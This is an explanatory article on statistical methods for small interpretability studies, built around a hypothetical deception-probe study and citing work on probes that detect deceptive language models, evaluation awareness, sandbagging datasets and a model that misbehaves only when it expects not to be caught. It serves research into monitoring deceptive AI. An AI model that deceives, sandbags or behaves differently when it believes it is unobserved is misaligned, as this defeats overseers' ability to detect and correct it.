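# Sample size, label noise and measurement precision in small-sample interpretability studies

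## What small interpretability studies measure and where errors enter

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of AI models, mostly large language models, by examining their internal computations. Many studies compare two groups of examples. For instance, a researcher might collect transcripts in which a model deceived someone and transcripts in which it was honest, take a measurement from inside the model on each one, and test whether the measurements differ between the groups. Often there are only a few dozen transcripts, so mislabelling a couple of them can change the result.

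### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. In current models, this vector is usually a list of thousands of numbers. People can seldom interpret a single number on its own, so researchers mostly work with weighted combinations of the numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label such as "deceptive" or "honest" from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a fixed weight and adds the products to get a score. For a toy activation vector (2, 1) and weights (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the example.

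Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe of this kind to find out whether models register the difference between a test and ordinary use. They started from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one:

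$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = a(x)\cdot\hat{v}$$

Here a(x) is the activation for prompt x, and a high score means the activation looks like ordinary use. The team then scored 200 other prompts, half from real conversations and half from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and repeated this on ten different draws of test prompts. In all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt from one group outscores a random prompt from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. Picking the best layer tends to inflate the result, because a model has dozens of layers and each layer's AUROC is noisy.

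In a steering experiment, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and observe the output. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model was on course to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the part of its internal state that represented "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". This example covers one poem and gives no numerical measure of the effect. To measure a steering effect, Heidari and colleagues added their probe direction to the activations while models answered 1,000 MASK prompts. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of test awareness, and the researchers subtracted the average rating without steering from the average with steering. The largest shift was about 0.7 points in one model and 0.2 in another.

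The final calculation is much the same whichever tool the researcher uses. With raw activations, it is the difference between the two groups' average readings. With a probe, it is the difference between the shares of each group that the probe flags. With steering, it is the average behaviour with the intervention minus the average without it.

### Why the samples are small

Heidari and colleagues could use hundreds of prompts because they could label each one by whether it came from a benchmark or a chat log. Examples of deception can't be labelled by source in this way, and they may also be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a future in which a developer has thousands of transcripts of good behaviour and a handful of bad ones, either because training has mostly worked or because the model misbehaves only when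 it predicts it won't be caught. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and found that adding many negative examples helped. On a spam-detection task, this raised AUROC by 0.045 on average compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

That paper's title is about training. The researchers scored the probes on a test set with as many positives as negatives, which they could do because they had only simulated scarcity. A developer with three real cases of misbehaviour may be able to train a probe, but has almost no cases left to test it on.

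Scenarios that tempt a model to deceive also take work to build. In one that several research groups use, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a scenario may work for one model but not another, so someone has to check it by hand for each model.

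Reading time also limits sample size. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits its method finds takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 40 prompts would take 120 hours. Researchers in a young field also have reasons to prefer close reading. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, points out that they don't yet know which summary statistics to trust, and that a number can hide the complexity they are studying.

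Paul Bogdan writes in *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* that data in this field is usually easy to collect, and that a researcher with a borderline result should collect more. That is good advice when the main work is running the model, but it helps much less when someone has to decide whether each transcript is deceptive.

### The running example

In a hypothetical study, a researcher runs a probe on 40 transcripts, 20 labeled "deceptive" and 20 labeled "honest".

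| Label | Flagged by the probe | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (20) | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Honest (20) | 7 | 13 | 35% |

The difference is 35 percentage points. At face value, the probe detects most of the deceptive transcripts, but a third of its 21 flags are false positives.

### Three sources of error

First, 40 transcripts may be too few. They are a sample of the transcripts the researcher could have collected, and another 40 would have given different counts even with perfect labels and a perfectly repeatable probe. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. The basic step is to replace one component's value with the value it takes on an altered prompt and record how much the output changes.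 Even when they computed this effect exactly, it varied a great deal between prompts of the same type. They also randomly resampled their datasets 100 times, reran the whole search each time, and found that the resulting circuits were unstable.

Labels can also be wrong. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of a dataset that has since been revised. In each prompt, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The labelling rule counts a wrong answer as deception if the model answers correctly without that pressure. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately told the user that it was deliberately trying to obstruct the plan. The rule would still label these transcripts deceptive. Researchers disagree about where deception begins, but a wrong answer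 is a poor example of it when the model immediately admits its intent.

In the 40-transcript study, a mistake like that puts an honest transcript into the deceptive group. If the probe treats it like other honest transcripts, this brings the two flag rates closer together. This is random label error, meaning that within each true category, the mistakes are unrelated to the quantity being measured. When they are related to it, the error is systematic. Suppose the labeller marks a transcript as deceptive whenever the word "secretly" appears, and the probe also reacts to that word. The labels and the probe will then agree more often than they should, and the difference between the flag rates will look too large. Adding transcripts fixes neither problem, because with 4,000 transcripts and the same faulty labelling, the researcher would get a very precise but still biased estimate.

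The third source is variation on repetition. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a lie on Monday and the truth on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the luck of which questions a test contains:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between repeated answers to the same question

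When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, variation across repeated answers typically contributed more than twice as much uncertainty as the choice of problems. A probe's readings of a finished transcript vary less, because the text is fixed and the activations are practically the same each time. In the invented study, repetition matters if the researcher reruns the scenarios, asks a second model to rate the responses again, or retrains the probe on a different draw of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained each of their probes on five or ten random reshuffles of the data.

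### The statistical terms, with numbers

The standard error is the typical distance by which an estimate would move if the researcher repeated the study with fresh examples. For a share p among n independent examples it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 14 flags in 20 transcripts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For 7 in 20, it is 11 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 15 points. Because the sample size n is under a square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many examples.

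A 95% confidence interval runs approximately from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Here that is 35 ± 29 percentage points, or 6 to 64, though the approximation is fairly rough with 20 transcripts in each group. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of valid uses over the long run, but that this does not give any one interval a 95% chance of containing it. Interpretability papers often leave the interval out. Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually summarize intervention experiments with a single number, which makes it hard for readers to tell a stable effect from an accident of sampling.

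Effect size is how big the difference is, in this case 35 points, regardless of the number of examples. A result of 140 flags in 200 versus 70 in 200 has the same effect size, but its standard error is just under 5 points instead of 15. What the researcher measured does affect the effect size. Bogdan notes that moderate accuracy from a probe that sees a single token may be more impressive than the accuracy of a probe that pools a whole response.

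In a small steering study, a researcher steers a model on 10 prompts, and for each prompt a judge picks the more deceptive of two responses, one steered and one unsteered. The judge picks the steered response 9 times. If steering had no effect, each verdict would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would occur in 22 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. That probability is the p-value, here 0.021. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05.

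A p-value is calculated by assuming that steering does nothing, so a p-value of 0.021 does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that steering does nothing. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation also relies on every other assumption in the analysis, including that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. In a study that compares groups by label, it also relies on the labels being correct. Misreadings are common even among people with advanced training in statistics, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies.

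Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose steering really does make the response more deceptive on 80% of prompts. With 10 prompts, significance requires at least 9 verdicts on the same side, and the study will get them in the expected direction only 38% of the time. A null result would therefore be very weak evidence that steering has no effect. With 20 prompts, 15 verdicts are enough, and power rises to 80%, the traditional standard for an adequate sample in psychology and neuroscience.

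AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest transcript, in which the probe gives the deceptive one the higher score, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive transcript scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The invented study reports only flags, so two transcripts tie when both or neither are flagged, and the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.35/2 = 0.675.

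### What a reader would want to know about the 40 transcripts

- Whether there are really 40 independent examples. Eight scenarios run five times each would also produce 40 transcripts, and the standard errors above would then probably be too small.
- Who assigned the labels, by what rule, and whether that person could see the probe's output. It would help a great deal to know how often a second, more careful reader disagreed.
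- When the researcher chose the layer and the threshold. Someone who tries a dozen combinations on these same transcripts and keeps the best can get a gap of this size with a much weaker probe.
- What else separates the groups. If the deceptive transcripts are longer, or come from different scenarios, the probe may be responding to that.
- Whether a fresh run of the same scenarios would give similar flag rates.
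- What the result is for. At the bottom of the interval, a gap of 6 points, the probe would be nearly useless as a monitor, while 64 points would be remarkable. The study is compatible with both, and standard tests put its p-value on different sides of 0.05.

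## Counting independent examples and setting the sample size

A study of 40 transcripts may not have 40 independent examples. Two examples are independent when knowing the result for one doesn't help predict the result for the other, and the standard error depends on how many independent examples there are. The unit of analysis is what the researcher counts as one independent example. It may be a token, a response, a prompt, a scenario or a whole dataset, and the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

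### Tokens from the same response

Bogdan showed how much the tokens of one response have in common. He ran a small language model on 50 multiple-choice exam questions and saved one layer's activation at every token, which gave him over 10,000 vectors. He trained a classifier to predict which response each vector came from. It was more than 90% accurate on held-out tokens, compared with 2% for random guessing. Bogdan worried that such high accuracy came from a bug, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

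Suppose someone uses those vectors to train a probe that predicts whether the model's final answer is correct. All the tokens in a response share one label. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by identifying which response a token came from, without learning anything about correctness. For this question, the dataset therefore has 50 independent examples, one per response.

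Researchers with little data usually test a probe by five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Grouped cross-validation puts all the rows from one group (here, one response) into the same part, so no response appears in both training and testing. This corrects the test, but the probe may still learn the quirks of individual responses during training. In one project, Bogdan kept only one token per response.

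Leakage between related rows can also push a score down. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which contradicts what the model remembers. With a random split of the rows, a test prompt often had its twin in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. With each pair kept on the same side of the split, it was 0.56.

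Grouping often makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), it changed AUROC by at most 0.003 for all five models, and in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), it changed accuracy by less than 2 points. A researcher can't know in advance whether grouping will matter, but checking takes almost no effort.

Grouping also protects only against overlap that the groups capture. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model fine-tuned on correct answers from the same model fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. Grouping by question lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models, but AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

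### Runs of the same scenario

Suppose that the 40 transcripts in the running example come from 8 scenarios, with 5 runs of each. Runs of one scenario share most of their prompt, so the probe will tend to treat them alike. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same scenario. The average of m runs then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

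For independent runs it would be σ²/m. The extra factor is what survey statisticians call the design effect, and dividing the number of transcripts by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{40}{1+4\times 0.5} \approx 13$$

With ρ = 0.5, the 40 transcripts therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effective sample size would be 40 if ρ were 0 and 8 if ρ were 1. The table gives the effective sample size for other designs.

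| Design | Transcripts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios, 5 runs each | 40 | 29 | 13 | 9 |
| 8 scenarios, 50 runs each | 400 | 68 | 16 | 9 |
| 20 scenarios, 2 runs each | 40 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 40 scenarios, 1 run each | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Running the same 8 scenarios ten times as often adds almost nothing to the effective sample size when ρ is 0.5 or more. However many runs there are, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is 16 when ρ is 0.5.

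The effect on the result depends on how the labels are distributed across the scenarios. If four scenarios produced all the deceptive transcripts and four others all the honest ones, the standard error of the 35-point difference grows by a factor of √3, from 15 points to 26. The 95% interval becomes −15 to 85, so we can no longer rule out that the probe does nothing. If every scenario produced transcripts of both kinds, anything that makes a scenario easy to flag raises both rates, so it partly cancels out of the difference. The standard error may then be smaller than 15 points, so it is well worth designing scenarios that yield both kinds.

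In practice, ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks for language models. On a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, where many problems are variants of one another, ρ was 0.74. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. On the other benchmark, which takes programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were equivalent to only about 26 tasks chosen at random. Runs of one deception scenario probably behave more like template variants than like tasks from one project, since they share nearly all their text.

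A researcher can estimate ρ from a pilot that includes enough scenarios. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. Pilots with six sources mostly predicted the spread to be between 38% too low and 20% too high. With only eight scenarios, repeating the calculation for several plausible values of ρ makes more sense than trusting one estimate.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) already counts this way, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses as one independent example. By the paper's calculation, counting every response separately would have inflated the effective sample size of one experiment more than a hundredfold.

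Clustered standard errors are a common alternative because they estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied them to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled. But eight scenarios are too few clusters for this method. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

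With only eight scenarios, the most transparent method is to calculate one flag rate per scenario and analyse those eight rates. If four scenarios are deceptive and four are honest, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Even if every deceptive scenario has a higher flag rate than every honest one, an exact test gives p = 2/70, or 0.029. If the lowest deceptive rate instead falls between the two highest honest rates, a rank test gives p = 0.057. This design can therefore reach significance at the 0.05 level only if the two groups separate completely, no matter how many times the researcher runs each scenario.

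### How many transcripts a comparison needs

From here on, suppose that the 40 transcripts are independent. To choose a sample size, the researcher decides which difference the study should be able to detect. For two groups of equal size with true flag rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. For true rates of 70% and 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.1225, or 28 transcripts per group. The study has 20 per group, which gives 66% power by the same approximation.

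The gap is squared in the denominator, so small gaps require many more transcripts. Detecting 55% against 35% takes 93 transcripts per group. A researcher who plans to run each scenario five times must also multiply the sample size by the design effect. At ρ = 0.5, the 28 transcripts per group become 84 if each scenario produces only one kind of transcript. These figures assume correct labels, and label errors raise them.

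For the gap in this formula, the smallest difference that would matter in practice is a better choice than an estimate from a pilot. If a monitor would be useless unless it flagged deceptive transcripts at least 20 points more often than honest ones, the study should be able to detect a 20-point gap. Pilot estimates can be very imprecise. The 35-point gap in the running example has an interval of 6 to 64 points, and the required sample sizes at the two ends differ by a factor of more than 100. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates the required sample size, with a simulation for when the two sets of results are correlated.

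### Why normal approximations fail here

The power formula and the intervals so far treat the share of flagged transcripts as normally distributed. This approximation works well with thousands of examples but can fail badly with 20, most obviously when the share is near 0% or 100%. If a probe flags all 20 deceptive transcripts, the standard error √(1 × 0 / 20) is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is too narrow for a sample of 20.

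In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew many true accuracies at random and generated small datasets from each. At 100 examples, the usual 95% interval, which uses the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow.

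They compared three replacements. For 14 flags in 20, where the normal approximation gives 50% to 90%:

- The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, 46% to 88%, works directly from the binomial distribution. It contains every true rate that wouldn't make a count as extreme as 14 too surprising. Its coverage is at least 95% at any sample size, but the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.
- The Wilson interval, 48% to 85%, is still an approximation. It works out the standard error separately for each candidate rate instead of plugging in the observed 70%, so it doesn't collapse at 0% or 100%.
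- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all true rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the data. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 14 and 1 + 6, whose middle 95% also runs from 48% to 85%.

For 20 flags in 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The two work about equally well for a single flag rate, but Wilson doesn't require the researcher to defend a prior. The Bayesian method extends more easily to other quantities, such as the difference between two rates. To get an interval for that difference, the researcher draws a few thousand pairs of values from the two Beta distributions, subtracts, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the running example, this gives roughly 3 to 58 points. When the simulated questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included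 the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

The choice of test also matters. For the running example, a two-proportion test gives p = 0.027 and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.056. Fisher's test holds the totals fixed, with 21 flags among 40 transcripts. If flags were unrelated to labels, 14 or more would fall in the deceptive group 2.8% of the time by chance, and 14 or more would fall in the honest group equally often, which together gives 0.056. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative at small sample sizes. That is fair, but the two-proportion test relies on the approximation that is in doubt. Researchers should describe a result as borderline if it is significant on only one of the two tests.

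Fisher's test also lowers the power. For true rates of 70% and 35%, the power is 47%, not the 66% from the formula, when calculated by adding up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that are significant under Fisher's test. A study that uses this test needs about 37 transcripts per group instead of 28.

### Comparing two probes on the same transcripts

Researchers often want to know whether one probe beats another. If both probes classify the same 40 transcripts, the results are paired, and only the transcripts that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the counts are as follows.

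| | Probe B right | Probe B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe A right** | 22 | 8 |
| **Probe A wrong** | 2 | 8 |

Probe A is right on 30 transcripts and probe B on 24, a lead of 15 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 10 transcripts on which exactly one probe is right. If the probes were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, so this is the same calculation as for the steering verdicts in the previous section. A split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, has probability

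$$p = 2\times\frac{1+10+45}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

The 15-point lead isn't significant at the 0.05 level. With fewer than six disagreements, no split can be significant, since even 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625. The normal approximation to the test, without a continuity correction, gives p = 0.058 for an 8 to 2 split. *MRI-Eval* (2026) follows a working convention of using the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements.

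Pairing is still a good idea. If the two probes had classified separate sets of 40 transcripts, the standard error of the difference would be 10 points; with shared transcripts it is 7.5. The smallest lead that a paired study can detect with 80% power depends on how often the probes disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the approximation

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{share of items with a disagreement}}{n}}$$

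In that paper, two systems disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, which gives 8.3 points. Ten disagreements in 40 transcripts would give 22 points. McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, so repeated runs of one scenario cause the same problem as before. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) handled this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole queries instead of individual rows.

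Comparing two AUROCs can take even more data. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) plans for about 500 interactions to show, with 80% power, that one model's AUROC is not worse than another's by more than a set margin. That figure assumes that the AUROCs are near 0.80 and that about 30% of the interactions are misaligned.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to turn such calculations into a general method for probes. In *On the data requirements of probing*, they asked how much data a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart, given a small pilot. They drew subsets of increasing size from large datasets for simple language tasks, such as telling past tense from present. At each size they trained both probes, then estimated the power by repeatedly sampling from the test results and counting how often McNemar's test was significant. BERT and GloVe, in the table below,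 are older systems that turn text into vectors.

| Comparison | Test examples that gave 80% power |
|---|---|
| BERT against BERT damaged by training on scrambled text | 256 |
| GloVe against GloVe with moderate noise added | 1,024 |
| BERT against GloVe | 4,096 |
| GloVe against GloVe with slight noise added | 16,384 |

Even the easiest comparison needed more than six times as many examples as the running study has. But the probes being compared were competent and had fairly similar accuracy. Telling a probe that works from one that doesn't would take far fewer examples.

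They also proposed a shortcut that needs no large dataset. It uses a formula from learning theory to find how many training examples would guarantee an error smaller than half the pilot's accuracy gap. The recommendations were large enough but varied widely between pilots. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from 158,315 to 4,600,037 training examples, when 16,384 (with 4,096 for testing) had been enough. The formula divides by the square of the gap, which was 4.9 points in one pilot and 0.9 in another. For a pair of probes with no detectable difference, the recommendations reached 7.8 million, which Zhu and colleagues themselves call meaningless. Their simulation has been much more reliable than the shortcut, and researchers can apply it to any pilot with enough disagreements.

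### Training a probe and testing it

A handful of positive examples may be enough to train a probe but is seldom enough to test one. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that training with extra negatives helped on an honesty task as well as on spam. With 1 to 10 positives, adding all 340 available honest answers raised AUROC on the honesty task by 0.055 over balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain shrank to 0.007 for honesty and to zero for spam. These figures are averages over the five types of probe that scored best, so they may slightly overstate the benefit.

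The benefit didn't clearly carry over to other data. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points. Doubling the positives with spam that a language model wrote from the few real examples helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, and even varied texts aren't independent examples if a model writes them from the same three originals, so a researcher can train on them but shouldn't count them in a test.

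A linear probe with far more inputs than examples can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random, so high training accuracy isn't evidence of a real signal. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The researchers therefore scored it only on examples outside its training set, and chose its settings by a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. They then reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, and required the real accuracy to beat the shuffled results. This permutation test is a good safeguard for any small probing study because it shows how well the same pipeline scores when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

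The number of positives usually limits a test. If a probe catches all three of the real cases of misbehaviour that a developer has kept for testing, the exact 95% interval for its detection rate is 29% to 100%. If it catches ten out of ten, the interval is 69% to 100%. Thousands of extra negatives don't narrow either interval, because the detection rate depends only on the positives. Negatives are needed to estimate the false-alarm rate, and checking a strict limit takes a lot of them. To show with 95% confidence that a probe flags fewer than 1% of honest transcripts, a researcher needs about 300 honest transcripts with no false alarms. The 20 in the running study are enough to notice a false-alarm rate of 35%, but too few to check a rate of 1%.

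Five-fold cross-validation uses each transcript to train four probes and test the fifth. With 40 transcripts there may be no alternative, but the five probes share most of their training data, so the spread of their scores isn't a reliable standard error.

### When the dataset is the unit

A recent test of deception probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters shows how much the unit to count depends on the claim. The researcher used three datasets released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: role-played deception, the insider-trading scenario, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For each model, the researcher trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on all three.

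Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new dialogues from the training dataset. It was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, over the 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-play did especially badly on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually scored the honest response higher.

The sandbagging dataset has 932 dialogues, and the standard errors of those low AUROCs were only about 0.01. These standard errors measure how much the AUROCs would vary across samples of sandbagging dialogues from the same source. For a claim about deception in general, the unit is the dataset, so the sample size is three. The 30 tests are not 30 independent examples, because they reuse the same three datasets and run all five models on the same texts.

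These results don't prove that deception probes can't generalise, because a larger model wrote the responses and the small models only read them. The datasets also differ in format: one uses free conversation and another uses multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which makes it quite likely that the probes had learned something about format rather than deception. A researcher who wants to claim that a probe detects deception would learn more from ten new kinds of deceptive situation, with a few dozen transcripts each, than from another thousand sandbagging dialogues.

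## Calculating what wrong labels do to a result

The sample sizes in the previous section are for correctly labelled data. Suppose that 2 of the 20 transcripts labelled "deceptive" are really honest, and 2 of the 20 labelled "honest" are really deceptive. If the errors are random, they tend to shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

### The attenuation factor

Let α be the share of the "deceptive" group that is really honest, and β the share of the "honest" group that is really deceptive. Let μ_D and μ_H be the average measurements for truly deceptive and truly honest transcripts, so that the true difference is D = μ_D − μ_H. Each labelled group is a mixture:

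$$\text{mean of "deceptive" group} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_D + \alpha\,\mu_H$$

$$\text{mean of "honest" group} = \beta\,\mu_D + (1-\beta)\,\mu_H$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$(1-\alpha-\beta)(\mu_D-\mu_H) = aD, \qquad a = 1-\alpha-\beta$$

Random label errors multiply the expected difference by the attenuation factor a. When α and β are both 0.1, a is 0.8, so the study will on average show four fifths of the true difference. If α + β reaches 1, the two groups have the same make-up and the expected difference is zero.

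A flag rate is an average of ones and zeros, so the same formula applies. Suppose the probe flags 70% of truly deceptive transcripts and 35% of truly honest ones. The group labeled "deceptive", with 18 deceptive transcripts and 2 honest ones, will have 18 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.35 = 13.3 flags on average. The group labeled "honest", with 18 honest transcripts and 2 deceptive ones, will have 18 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.7 = 7.7. The expected flag rates are therefore 66.5% and 38.5%, a gap of 28 points instead of the 35 that correct labels would give.

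The derivation assumes that mislabeled honest transcripts have the same average measurement as correctly labeled ones, and likewise for deceptive transcripts. It also describes the average over many possible studies, but in a single small study, the wrong labels may happen to widen the gap.

If the true difference is zero, aD is also zero, so random label errors don't produce extra false positives. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, confirmed this by simulating genetic studies that compare patients with healthy people. With misdiagnosis rates up to 15%, the false-positive rate of their test stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its nominal level. Label errors do reduce power, which makes a null result harder to interpret.

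### What happens to AUROC

AUROC compares a random member of one group with a random member of the other. Each member's label may be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the one labelled "deceptive" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1−α)(1−β) | A |
| Both transcripts really honest | α(1−β) | 0.5 |
| Both transcripts really deceptive | (1−α)β | 0.5 |
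| Both labels wrong | αβ | 1−A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{apparent AUROC} = 0.5 + a\,(A-0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.99 appears to have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.89. A perfect probe appears to have 0.90, and no probe can be expected to do better on those labels. The first probe actually misranks about one pair in 100, although an AUROC of 0.89 would suggest one in nine.

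Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this relation for any classifier that produces a score. The apparent AUROC rises whenever the true AUROC does, so the probe that is best on the noisy labels is also best on the correct ones, given enough data. With a small sample, the best probe is harder to identify because label errors shrink the differences between probes. If two probes have true AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.94, the labels above reduce the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.04.

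### The cost in sample size

A standardised difference, d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within a group. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power and correct labels, the number of examples needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.8^2} = 24.5$$

for d = 0.8, so 25 per group are enough.

Label errors change the formula in two places. The difference shrinks from d to ad. Each labelled group also becomes more spread out, because it now mixes two populations whose means are d apart, and this raises the variance from 1 to 1 + α(1−α)d². If both groups have the same share of errors, the formula becomes

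$$n = \frac{15.68\,\bigl[1+\alpha(1-\alpha)d^2\bigr]}{(ad)^2}$$

With 10% of labels wrong, the study needs 15.68 × 1.0576 / 0.64² = 40.5 examples per group, which rounds up to 41. With 25% wrong, it needs 15.68 × 1.12 / 0.4² = 109.8, which rounds up to 110. The last column of the table shows the study's power if the researcher ignores the errors and uses only 25 examples per group.

| Errors in each group | Attenuation factor | Apparent d | Needed per group | Power with 25 per group |
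|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 25 | 81% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.72 | 32 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 41 | 59% |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.56 | 55 | 48% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 110 | 27% |

Most of the increase comes from a² in the denominator. Dividing the error-free sample size by a² gives a quick estimate of about 38 at 10% errors and 98 at 25%. How the errors are split between the groups hardly matters. If one group has 20% errors and the other has none, a is still 0.8 and the required sample size is still 41. A t-test needs about one more example per group than these normal approximations give.

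The same reasoning applies to flag rates. For true rates of 70% and 35%, the previous section's formula gave 28 transcripts per group. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the expected rates become 66.5% and 38.5%, and the formula gives 46 per group. With the running study's 20 per group, power falls from 66% to about 46%.

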